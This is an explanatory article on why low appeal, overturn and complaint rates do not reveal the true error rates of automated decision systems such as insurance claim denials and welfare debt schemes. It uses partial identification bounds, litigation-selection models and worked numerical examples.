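# Low appeal rates and the hidden error rates of automated decision systems

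## What do appeal rates, overturn rates and error rates measure?

Automated decision systems are computer systems that make or shape decisions about individual people, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, a welfare agency demands money back, or a platform removes a post. The company or public body that uses such a system is its deployer. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person concerned, such as a denial, a debt notice or a removal, and the person can often appeal it. Deployers already have counts of these appeals, so the counts are easy to publish, and deployers often cite low ones as evidence that their systems decide accurately. How far the counts support that claim depends on what they measure.

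### From full automation to a score that staff follow

Automated decision systems range from software that decides cases without human review to software that gives a score or recommendation to a member of staff, who makes the decision. The law has mostly addressed full automation. Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under a literal reading, a deployer could avoid the rule by having an employee accept whatever the software proposes.

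The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that loophole in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies banks with credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the banks give that score a determining role in granting credit.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a score influences a decision. UnitedHealthcare and Humana, two American insurers, face lawsuits over nH Predict, a model that the plaintiffs say wrongly cut off care for elderly and disabled patients. The insurers deny wrongdoing and say that a human is always involved. In The Week's *When the insurer says ‘no’*, Amber Lynch, a former case manager at NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the model, says the company expected her to follow the algorithm's coverage decisions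 precisely. Both accounts could be true, since a person can sign a denial without making the decision. When counting errors, a score that staff follow this way should be treated as full automation, because nobody corrects the software's mistakes before they affect people.

### One denial, step by step

Suppose an insurer's software compares a patient's claim for a back scan with the coverage rules and returns a denial. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies treat individuals, has long dealt with what should happen after a decision like this. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, present the Australian version as a model for automated systems. Ideally, the agency warns the person before making an adverse decision and hears their response. It then sends a notice of the decision, with instructions for seeking review. The person can ask for a statement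 of reasons, which should give the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasoning. The agency usually reviews its own decision first. An outside tribunal can then examine the facts, law and policy afresh and substitute a new decision. A court can consider only whether the process was lawful, and it sends the case back if it was not.

An American patient with private insurance follows a similar path: an internal appeal to the insurer, then an external appeal to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that enrollees in plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed, and enrollees took about 4% of those upheld denials to an external reviewer. Multiplying these rates shows that fewer than three in 10,000 denials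 reached an external reviewer.

The patient can stop at any step. The insurer's records then contain a denial and no challenge, just as they would if the denial had been correct and the patient had agreed with it.

### Four rates and their denominators

People use four rates to describe a set of decisions, often without stating the numerator and denominator. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that someone formally challenges. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, fully or partly. The complaint rate is the number of complaints, formal or informal, per decision, customer or user. The error rate is the share of all adverse decisions that are wrong.

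A hypothetical insurer shows how much appeal, overturn and error rates can differ. It handles 100,000 claims in a year, approving 90,000 and denying 10,000. In 2,000 of the denials, it should have paid, given the policy and the patient's actual condition. Patients appeal 100 denials, and reviewers reverse 80 of those. Another 150 patients complain by phone or in writing.

| Rate | Count | Divided by | Result |
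|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 100 appeals | 10,000 denials | 1% |
| Overturn rate | 80 reversals | 100 appeals | 80% |
| Complaint rate | 150 complaints | 100,000 claims | 0.15% |
| Error rate | 2,000 wrong denials | 10,000 denials | 20% |

The rows are consistent with one another. This example assumes that all 80 reversals corrected real errors and that the 20 failed appeals deserved to fail. That leaves 1,920 wrong denials among the 9,900 that nobody appealed, or 19.4%. Patients with a wrong denial appeal 4% of the time (80 of 2,000) and those with a correct denial 0.25% of the time (20 of 8,000), so a wrong denial is sixteen times as likely to be appealed. This sorting is called selection into appeal. It explains why the overturn rate can be four times the error rate while 96% of the errors go uncorrected.

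The insurer could fill in the first three rows of the table from its own records, but the last row requires knowing whether each of the 10,000 denials was correct. The first three rows would be the same even if only 80 denials had been wrong, an error rate of 0.8%.

The invented appeal and overturn rates are plausible. In KFF's marketplace figures, the appeal rate is below 1%, though the overturn rate is only about a third. For prior authorization, where the insurer must approve a treatment before it goes ahead, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that patients and doctors rarely appeal denials, and that 67% of appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the American public insurance for older people. Neither KFF analysis includes an error rate to compare with the invented 20%.

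### Three senses of "wrong"

An error rate also needs a reference standard, meaning the rule, evidence and reviewer used to judge each decision. Suppose that 50 of the 80 successful appeals each relied on a doctor's letter that the insurer had not received when it denied the claim. Whether those denials count as errors depends on whether the standard includes evidence the insurer didn't have.

Judged on the file as it stood, the decisions overturned on new evidence were not errors, because the software applied the rules correctly to the documents it had. By this standard, the appeals exposed 30 errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff on measuring content moderation, similarly counts a removal as wrong only if it breaks the platform's own fixed policy on the same evidence. It treats a decision made on new evidence as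 a new decision. This definition suits a deployer that wants to know how well its software processes the evidence it receives.

On the full facts, all 80 denials were wrong, because the patients were entitled to payment throughout. This is the usual sense of "wrongful denial", an adverse decision that the applicable rules and the true facts do not support. It includes errors that an inspection of the software would miss. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. A lost letter or a mistyped income figure is an example.

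A decision can also be wrong in procedure. The insurer may have denied a claim that the policy excluded, but failed to give reasons or explain how to appeal. A court would object to that even if the patient was owed nothing. An audit that counted procedural faults could therefore report a higher error rate than an audit of outcomes for the same decisions, even if both audits were accurate.

A reversal does not prove that the original decision was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues list reversals made for other reasons, such as goodwill or a change of policy. A failed appeal does not prove the decision right either, because the second reviewer may misread the rules in the same way. External reviewers are further removed from the original decision, but they can also be wrong. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) uses external insurance appeals as a proxy for unbiased adjudication,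 but still distinguishes what ought to happen in a case from what is likely to happen, because opinion, bias and money can all affect the result.

### Errors in the person's favour

The invented insurer will also have paid some claims that it should have refused, say 900 of its 90,000 approvals. Appeals cannot reveal these wrongful approvals, and the people who receive them have no reason to report them. Counting wrongful denials and wrongful approvals together, the insurer gets 2.9% of its 100,000 decisions wrong. Both this figure and the 20% error rate among denials are correct, but the 20% is more useful to a patient whose claim has been denied.

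Somebody other than the beneficiary has to find wrongful approvals. On a platform, where the equivalent is a post that breaks the rules but stays up, other users can report it. Where money is at stake, the deployer has its own reason to look. SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, reported on a government scheme that matched data from different agencies to recover $4 billion in welfare overpayments. Finding wrongful denials is largely left to the people who received them.

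### The right to contest, and the inference drawn from it

Those people have a right to object, which lawmakers and researchers have made the standard safeguard for automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR descends from a provision in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive that was inspired by French law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes that earlier provision as a "dead letter" in practice. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions of any consequence only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it might for a welfare agency, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" of protection, and it does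 not list a right to contest among them.

Bayamlioğlu's *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats this right as a due process provision, a guarantee of fair procedure. The regulation gives little detail on how the right should work. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) cites earlier scholars who called the right the "backbone" of Article 22 but "barely articulated" there.

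Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which deployers may make them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft from the Council, which represents the member governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, and the amendments were not yet law.

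Outside Europe, the idea has spread through ethical guidelines. Australia made contestability one of eight principles in its AI Ethics Framework, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 public submissions that touched on it. The contributors disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it protects individuals and expected it to use the same processes as challenges to human decisions. It is attractive as a safeguard largely because those procedures already exist and a reviewer can often settle whether a claim was payable without examining the model. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes contestation, which concerns whether a decision was correct, from a right to an explanation, which concerns why it was made.

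However, Lyons and her co-authors caution in their paper on administrative law that reviewing decisions one at a time may not reveal faults that run through a whole system, such as a discriminatory bias. They suggest audits to find such faults.

Deployers nevertheless use the record of individual challenges as evidence that a whole system is accurate. They infer from the small number of appeals that few decisions are wrong. This relies on the seldom stated assumption that most people who receive a wrong decision will challenge it. In the invented example, 4% of the people who receive a wrong decision challenge it.

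The Australian welfare scheme shows how little a complaint rate captures. In *Centrelink Debt*, a transcript of his remarks, Christian Porter, then the responsible minister, said that the scheme's success "can be measured very quickly". He cited $300 million in money owed and 276 complaints from 169,000 completed reviews, a complaint rate of 0.16%. SBS quoted him as saying that the system was "working incredibly well", and reported that he declined to say how many people were challenging their letters. The New Daily's *Government defends controversial Centrelink debt system as complaints continue* (2017) reports him as saying that the debt was repayable in 80% of cases and that the other 20% were resolved, generally by people supplying information online. If those percentages cover the same 169,000 reviews, some 33,800 ended without a debt, about 120 for every complaint. The 20% is not an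 error rate, because the letters asked for information and arguably no decision had yet gone against anybody. The 80% counts debts the agency went on to claim, which may or may not have been owed.

Official statistics can also rest on the same inference. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify what "accuracy" should be computed from, and that a platform could define it as the share of decisions that were not overturned after a complaint. By that definition, the invented insurer is 99.2% accurate despite its 2,000 wrongful denials, and would have been 100% accurate if its reviewers had rejected every appeal.

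## What can appeal data alone tell us about accuracy?

The invented insurer's 99.2% would be its true accuracy only if all 9,900 unappealed denials had been correct. The appeal records contain no information about whether they were, and a short formula shows how much the true accuracy depends on it.

### From two known rates to a range

Take all the adverse decisions a deployer makes in a year. Let *a* be the appeal rate and *r* the overturn rate, and assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes, so that every reversal marks an error and every upheld decision was right. Appealed decisions then contribute *a* × *r* to the error rate. The unappealed share is 1 − *a*. If a fraction *q* of those decisions are wrong, they contribute (1 − *a*) × *q*. Adding the two gives:

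error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*

For the invented insurer, *a* is 1%, *r* is 80% and *q* is 19.4%, so the error rate is 0.8% + 19.2% = 20%.

A real deployer knows *a* and *r*, but it doesn't know *q* unless somebody checks unappealed decisions, as Michigan eventually did with its automated fraud findings against unemployment claimants. Without such a check, *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the records are consistent with any error rate from *ar* (if *q* is 0) to *ar* + 1 − *a* (if *q* is 1). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so the fewer people appeal, the less the deployer can learn about the error rate from its records.

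Three sets of American figures show how wide the range is in practice. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports an appeal rate of 11.5% for denied requests and an overturn rate of 80.7%. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' June 2024 denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. In the nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that reviewers reverse over 90% of denials.

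| Decisions | Appeal rate (*a*) | Overturn rate (*r*) | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Based on the first row, the number of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from about 380,000 to about 4 million.

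If the reversals corrected real errors, the lower limit from the nursing-facility figures still rules out any claim that 90% of those denials were right. For the Medicare Advantage figures, it helps to ask how large *q* would have to be to change a conclusion. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a paper on basketball referees whose decisions the league reviews selectively, summarises its results with such tipping points. To claim that 90% of the 2024 denials were correct, an insurer would have to believe that fewer than 1% of the unappealed ones were wrong, although insurers reversed four in five of the denials that people appealed. A critic who claimed that most denials were wrong would need *q* to exceed 46%. Appeal data cannot refute either claim, but the insurer's looks much harder to defend.

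### "Few appeal" and "90% are reversed"

The figures alleged against nH Predict give no information about whether unappealed denials were correct, so people can draw opposite conclusions from them. By those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Someone who concludes from the low appeal rate that the model is accurate assumes that the other 99,800 denials are correct (*q* = 0). The plaintiffs, who claim a "90% error rate", assume that unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones are overturned (*q* = *r*), which would make about 89,800 of the 99,800 wrong.

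The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of "patient claim denials" are reversed through appeals or hearings, without specifying that this is a share of appealed denials. It has to be, because if only 0.2% of denials are appealed, appeals cannot reverse more than 0.2% of all denials. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the complaint takes it from KFF data on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which cover a different population from Medicare Advantage. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both numbers. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. The third row of the table is therefore calculated from contested allegations. The model's error rate may well be high, but a 90% overturn rate among so few cases cannot establish that it is 90%.

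### Partial identification

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the range used here and applied it to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. The researchers wanted to know what share had a home six months after a first interview, but they could not find everyone again. Of 106 men, they found 64, and 21 of those had a home. The share for all 106 was therefore between 20%, if none of the 42 missing men had a home, and 59%, if all of them did.

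Finding a man again corresponds to an appeal, and having a home corresponds to a wrong decision. The range from 20% to 59% was informative, as Manski thought, because the researchers had found 60% of the men. If they had found only 11.5%, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appeal, the range would have been 88.5 percentage points wide.

More data of the same kind would not help. A larger survey would reduce sampling error, but it would still lack data on the missing men. KFF's figures already cover millions of denials, and another year of them would produce another wide range.

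To narrow it, somebody must either examine unappealed decisions or make an assumption about them. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. He also notes that observed outcomes cannot refute an assumption about the missing ones. An insurer that assumes *q* is 0 will never find evidence against that assumption in its own appeal records.

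Researchers often assume that missing outcomes resemble observed ones in comparable cases. This assumption appears in work on selective labels, the problem of judging an algorithm when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded. For example, courts see whether a defendant offends while awaiting trial only if a judge released that person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, outcomes are missing at random. When the judge saw something that the records omit, the paper obtains only partial identification, meaning a range of possible answers.

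An insurer could try the same adjustment, comparing appealed and unappealed denials for patients of the same age with the same diagnosis. But patients usually decide whether to appeal, and they know things about their condition that are not in the file. The adjustment fails if that knowledge affects who appeals.

### Why contested cases are unrepresentative

Legal scholars encountered this problem in court statistics. The classic paper, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), examines which disputes go to trial and which settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains Priest and Klein's model and reviews which parts of it have held up.

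Priest and Klein placed each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Plaintiffs should win on one side of the standard and lose on the other. Neither party knows exactly where its case lies, so each makes an estimate with some error. A trial costs more than a settlement, and the parties go to trial only if they disagree enough to make the extra cost seem worthwhile:

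*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

Here *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages at stake.

The parties disagree most about the plaintiff's chances in close cases. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the plaintiff places a case exactly on the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both parties place the case much further below the standard, the same difference in their estimates gives probabilities of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. If a trial would add costs equal to 20% of the damages, the parties go to court over the close case and settle the obvious one.

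The cases that reach trial therefore lie near the standard, about equally on either side. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win around half of these cases when both sides had equal stakes and could predict trials accurately, whatever share of all plaintiffs had a good claim. But most studies find win rates other than 50%, and several later models of litigation do not imply that rate. There is even less reason to expect it for appeals to an insurer, because a patient can appeal without the two sides first bargaining over a settlement. Priest and Klein also thought that win rates could reveal nothing about the underlying disputes. Klerman and Lee consider this too pessimistic, because comparisons across courts or over time can be informative under plausible assumptions.

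The claim that contested cases are not a random sample did hold up. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), a comparison of published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, applies it to the choice to appeal as well as the choice to go to trial. We can't tell from this claim which way the sample is skewed, and that matters for the next assumption.

### The overturn rate as an upper limit

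Most people would guess that someone with a wrong decision is more likely to appeal than someone with a right one. If so, appealed decisions are at least as likely to be wrong as unappealed ones, and *q* cannot exceed *r*. Putting *r* in place of *q* gives the largest error rate still possible:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*r* = *r*

The overturn rate becomes the upper limit on the error rate. The range narrows to between 9.3% and 80.7% for Medicare Advantage, and to between 17.1% and 95% for nursing-facility admissions. On the figures alleged against nH Predict, the error rate would be at most 90%.

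Assuming that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones narrows the range of possible error rates more where most appeals fail. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, KFF reports that people appealed 6.4% of denied prior authorization requests in 2022 and that 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. Without the assumption, anywhere from none to all of the unappealed denials could be wrong, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 1.8% to 95.4%. With it, the range is 1.8% to 28.7%.

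The assumption is least useful in the cases where it is most plausible. For nursing-facility admissions, it would be false only if more than 95% of the unappealed denials were wrong, while for traditional Medicare it would be false if 30% of them were.

Studies of court cases differ on whether stronger claims are more likely to settle or go to trial. Klerman and Lee describe research by Studdert and Mello, who had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including claims that had settled. Most of the claims in which the experts found a medical error had settled, and 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the other claims. Klerman's own research on thirteenth-century England found the opposite. For a short period, juries there gave verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. They found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37%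 in the settled ones.

The comparison with malpractice is more worrying for a deployer's statistics. Suppose an insurer pays the claims it most obviously denied by mistake after a phone call from the doctor, without recording an appeal. The formal appeals will then be mostly weaker cases. Reviewers might overturn only 10% of them even though 20% of all the original denials were wrong. Anyone who took the overturn rate as an upper limit on the error rate would then set that limit at half the true rate.

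### Shavell's case for taking the lower limit

A stronger assumption would put the error rate at the bottom of the range. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that legal systems let losing parties start appeals, rather than having higher courts choose which decisions to re-examine, because losing parties often know whether the decision was a mistake. Letting them appeal uses that knowledge, and the higher court has to hear only a fraction of cases.

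Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the condition under which people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong. The condition is *R*c > *c* > *R*n, where *R*c is what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was an error, *R*n is what they can expect to gain if it was not, and *c* is the cost of appealing.

Suppose the patient's back scan costs $2,000, and reviewers reverse 80% of wrong denials and 10% of correct ones. An appeal is worth $1,600 to a patient whose denial was wrong and $200 to one whose denial was correct. If appealing costs $500 in time and effort, only wrongly denied patients appeal. If it costs $100, everyone does, but a $300 fee would deter those who were correctly denied. If it costs $1,800, nobody appeals, but with a $1,000 subsidy, only wrongly denied patients would.

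With appeals priced this way, no unappealed decision is wrong, so *q* is 0 and the error rate is *ar*, or 9.3% for Medicare Advantage. That figure is correct only if reviewers catch every error. In the example, they miss a fifth. Since only wronged patients appeal, every failed appeal is an error that the reviewer missed, and the error rate would equal the appeal rate, 11.5%. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) notes that Shavell's model generally allows for such misses.

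The people affected must be able to tell whether the decision was wrong, and reviewers must reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones. For everyone, the cost of appealing must also fall between the expected gain from appealing a right decision and the expected gain from appealing a wrong one, which is hard to achieve when claims differ in size. If an appeal costs $500, a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a $100 blood test will not appeal, because an 80% chance of success is worth only $80. A patient whose insurer correctly refuses a $20,000 operation will appeal, because a 10% chance of success is worth $2,000. A single cost therefore deters appeals against small errors but not weak appeals over large sums. Shavell considers both imperfect knowledge and differences between litigants as complications of the basic model.

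In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, Schwartz (1995) objected that Shavell's model treats judges as automatons. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge can infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it. But once judges do that, people whose decisions were correct will appeal too, and an appeal will no longer indicate an error. Shavell replied that judges should decide on what happened at trial, and that citing the appeal itself as a reason would look unseemly and might be grounds for reversal. It is less clear what would stop an insurer's appeals staff from treating an appeal as evidence of error.

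Real courts do not look much like the ideal version of the model. Shavell reported in 2010 that about three-quarters of American court appeals fail. Many litigants are probably appealing correct decisions, since otherwise the appeals courts would be leaving three-quarters of the errors brought to them in place. Shavell suggests that litigants do this because they don't pay their opponent's costs or the court's. Nothing in the three American examples suggests that anyone has set the price of an appeal to separate right decisions from wrong ones. An organisation that presents its reversals as a count of its errors is assuming that this separation is perfect.

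### Mistakes by reviewers

A reversal does not necessarily prove an error, although the discussion so far has treated it as proof. KFF notes that a high overturn rate raises questions about the original denials but could also mean that the first requests lacked the required documents. Whether a denial made for that reason was an error depends on the reference standard.

A reviewer may also concede to save money. If an insurer would have to pay a doctor $200 to review a disputed $150 claim, paying the claim is cheaper whether or not the denial was correct. An insurer that routinely conceded small claims would have a high overturn rate even if its software made few mistakes.

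A decision upheld on appeal can still be wrong. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer that issued a denial usually handles the first appeal itself. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that insurers overturned 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–16, and that independent reviewers at higher levels of appeal overturned some of the denials that insurers had upheld. OIG did not examine medical records to see which denials were appropriate, so the report does not measure how often the insurers or the independent reviewers were wrong.

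Allowing for these mistakes changes the formula. Let *s* be the share of reversals that corrected real errors and *m* the share of upheld decisions that were nevertheless wrong. Then:

error rate = *a*[*rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*] + (1 − *a*)*q*

If only half of the Medicare Advantage reversals corrected real errors, and a quarter of the upheld denials were wrong, the range of possible error rates shifts from 9.3–97.8% to 5.2–93.7%. The range is still 88.5 percentage points wide, because knowing more about the reviewers' accuracy doesn't show how many unappealed denials were wrong. If we know nothing about the reviewers' accuracy, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

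### Falling complaints

Deployers sometimes cite a fall in complaints since they introduced a system. Even if complaints are a poor measure of accuracy, a fall might show that it is improving, but only if people are as ready to complain as they were before.

Suppose that of the invented insurer's 150 complaints, 120 came from the 2,000 patients with a wrong denial and 30 from the 8,000 with a correct one. The following year, the insurer again denies 10,000 of 100,000 claims, but new software raises the number of wrong denials to 3,000. The insurer also moves its complaints form to a web page that few people find, which makes every patient half as likely to complain.

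| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Error rate among denials | 20% | 30% |
| Complaints from patients with wrong denials | 120 (6%) | 90 (3%) |
| Complaints from patients with correct denials | 30 (0.38%) | 13 (0.19%) |
| Complaint rate per claim | 0.15% | 0.10% |

Complaints fall by almost a third even though wrong denials rise by half. Faulty notices could have the same effect without any change to the website. According to the inspector general's 2018 report, in 2015 Medicare's auditors cited 45% of the contracts they examined because denial letters contained incomplete or incorrect information. Such errors may make a successful appeal harder.

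The complaint rate can also fall because the number of claims grows. If the insurer processes another 100,000 routine claims and approves them all, the original 150 complaints make up 0.075% of claims. The rate is half what it was, but the same 2,000 patients still have wrongly denied claims.

A rising appeal rate is just as ambiguous. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded each year. Insurers may have made more mistakes, or patients and doctors may have become more willing to challenge the same mistakes.

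### Comparisons between groups

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose the invented insurer's 10,000 denials in the first year are split equally between younger and older patients. Younger patients file 85 of the 100 appeals and win 70, while older patients file 15 and win 10. The insurer therefore reverses 1.4% of younger patients' denials and 0.2% of older patients', so the software appears to be wrong seven times as often for younger patients.

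Those records fit 1,000 wrong denials in each group equally as well as 600 among the younger patients and 1,400 among the older ones. In the second case, the older group has more than twice the error rate, although it looks better served. Even with perfect reviewers, appeal data alone can show which of two groups has the higher error rate only if their appeal rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, the two groups' ranges of possible error rates always overlap.

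Comparing insurers presents the same difficulty. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in KFF's analysis, Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, 51%. It overturned 0.8% of its denials on appeal, compared with 9.3% for all insurers. Kaiser may well be more accurate, but its doctors may also be less inclined to file formal appeals, because Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group.

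Appeal rates and overturn rates can rank the same services differently. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Ambulance transport therefore appears to have the more serious problem by appeal rate but not by overturn rate. In 2018, the inspector general treated low appeal rates as a reason for scrutiny, recommending that Medicare's administrators increase their oversight of contracts with extremely high overturn rates, low appeal rates, or both.

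## Why do people leave wrong decisions unchallenged?

Before patients appeal a wrong denial, they have to hear about it, recognise the mistake and hold someone responsible. They must also know they can appeal, gather evidence before the deadline and think the effort worthwhile. Only some of these steps depend on how bad the mistake was.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how grievances disappear before they reach any institution. It divides the path from injury to complaint into three stages, naming, blaming and claiming, and illustrates them with shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years. At first, the workers took their trouble breathing for granted. Naming meant coming to see it as a disease, blaming meant holding their employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claiming meant asking that company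 for a remedy. The paper argues that most people drop out before they complain to whoever is responsible.

### How 2,000 errors become 81 appeals

For automated decisions, it helps to split these stages into six steps. The table applies invented pass rates to the 2,000 patients the hypothetical insurer wrongly denied. Each rate is a share of the people who passed the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass | Patients left |
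|---|---|---|
| Learn of the denial | 90% | 1,800 |
| See that it is wrong | 50% | 900 |
| Hold the insurer responsible | 90% | 810 |
| Know that they can appeal | 40% | 324 |
| Gather the evidence in time | 50% | 162 |
| Expect the gain to exceed the cost | 50% | 81 |

The result, 4%, matches the share of wrongly denied patients who appealed in the original example. If every patient knew they could appeal, only about 200, or 10%, would do so. Even if four in five people passed each step, only 26% would appeal.

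This calculation doesn't depend on the insurer's accuracy. If all 10,000 denials were wrong, the same pass rates would still produce a 4% appeal rate, and the insurer could truthfully report that 96% of its denials went unchallenged.

### Decisions that nobody hears about

Some people don't challenge a decision because the deployer never tells them about it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of American states that used algorithms without notifying people of decisions, explaining them adequately or saying how to appeal. Defective notices also kept people in Michigan from contesting automated fraud findings.

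When an online platform removes a post, the author will probably find out, but if it shows the post to fewer people, the author may just think that nobody was interested. The appeal rate for such unnoticed restrictions is zero, however many are mistaken. Counting them also lowers the overall appeal rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 300 appeals, and silently reduces the visibility of another 90,000 posts. Its appeal rate is 3% for removals but 0.3% for all restrictions.

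### Recognising the mistake

Patients may not realize that a denial is wrong, because it is hard to tell without knowing what their policy covers. In *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023) found that 65% of people with a denied claim had difficulty understanding what their insurance covered, and about half struggled with the statements that set out what the insurer will pay.

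People who receive an explanation for a decision may still lack the evidence to challenge it. In Stewart's example, a loan applicant learns that the lender rejected them for "insufficient credit history" but can't check that assessment or see how the lender treated similar people. Stewart calls this "explanation without evidence". Stewart also examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had some access to evidence and in one of the 11 where they had none.

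Stewart says this gap is almost certainly due to selection, and the coding makes it even harder to interpret. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for someone with a strong case. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many more people would win if deployers opened their files.

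Surveys can't easily count people who fail to recognise a mistake. Felstiner and colleagues note that asking people about symptoms may lead them to notice an injury. They suggest that researchers could sometimes inspect documents instead, such as loan papers to find house buyers with unfair contracts. The survey that Pollitz and colleagues analysed counted denied claims only for care that the patient *thought* was covered, so its results leave out anyone who wrongly believed that their policy excluded the care.

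### What patients know about appealing

KFF (2023) asked 3,605 insured American adults whether the law let them challenge an insurer's refusal to cover needed care before a government agency or an outside medical expert. Only 40% knew that it did, while 51% were unsure and 9% wrongly said no. Some of those who were unsure may still have known that they could appeal to the insurer itself.

Not knowing about the formal appeals process did not stop people from acting. Among those with a denied claim, 84% took some action over their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer or asking their doctor for help, but only 15% filed a formal appeal. That problem was not always the denied claim, so the 15% is only a rough estimate of the share who appealed a denial.

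A more recent survey produced a much higher figure. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, based on interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025, 21% said an insurer had denied them or a family member care a doctor had recommended. About half of them challenged the denial. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had the right to make one, or didn't know whom to contact. Not knowing whom to blame was less of an obstacle, since nearly nine in ten people held the insurer responsible. According to TechTarget, an earlier Commonwealth Fund survey found that 45% of people who did not challenge a denial were unaware of their appeal rights, and 23% didn't have time.

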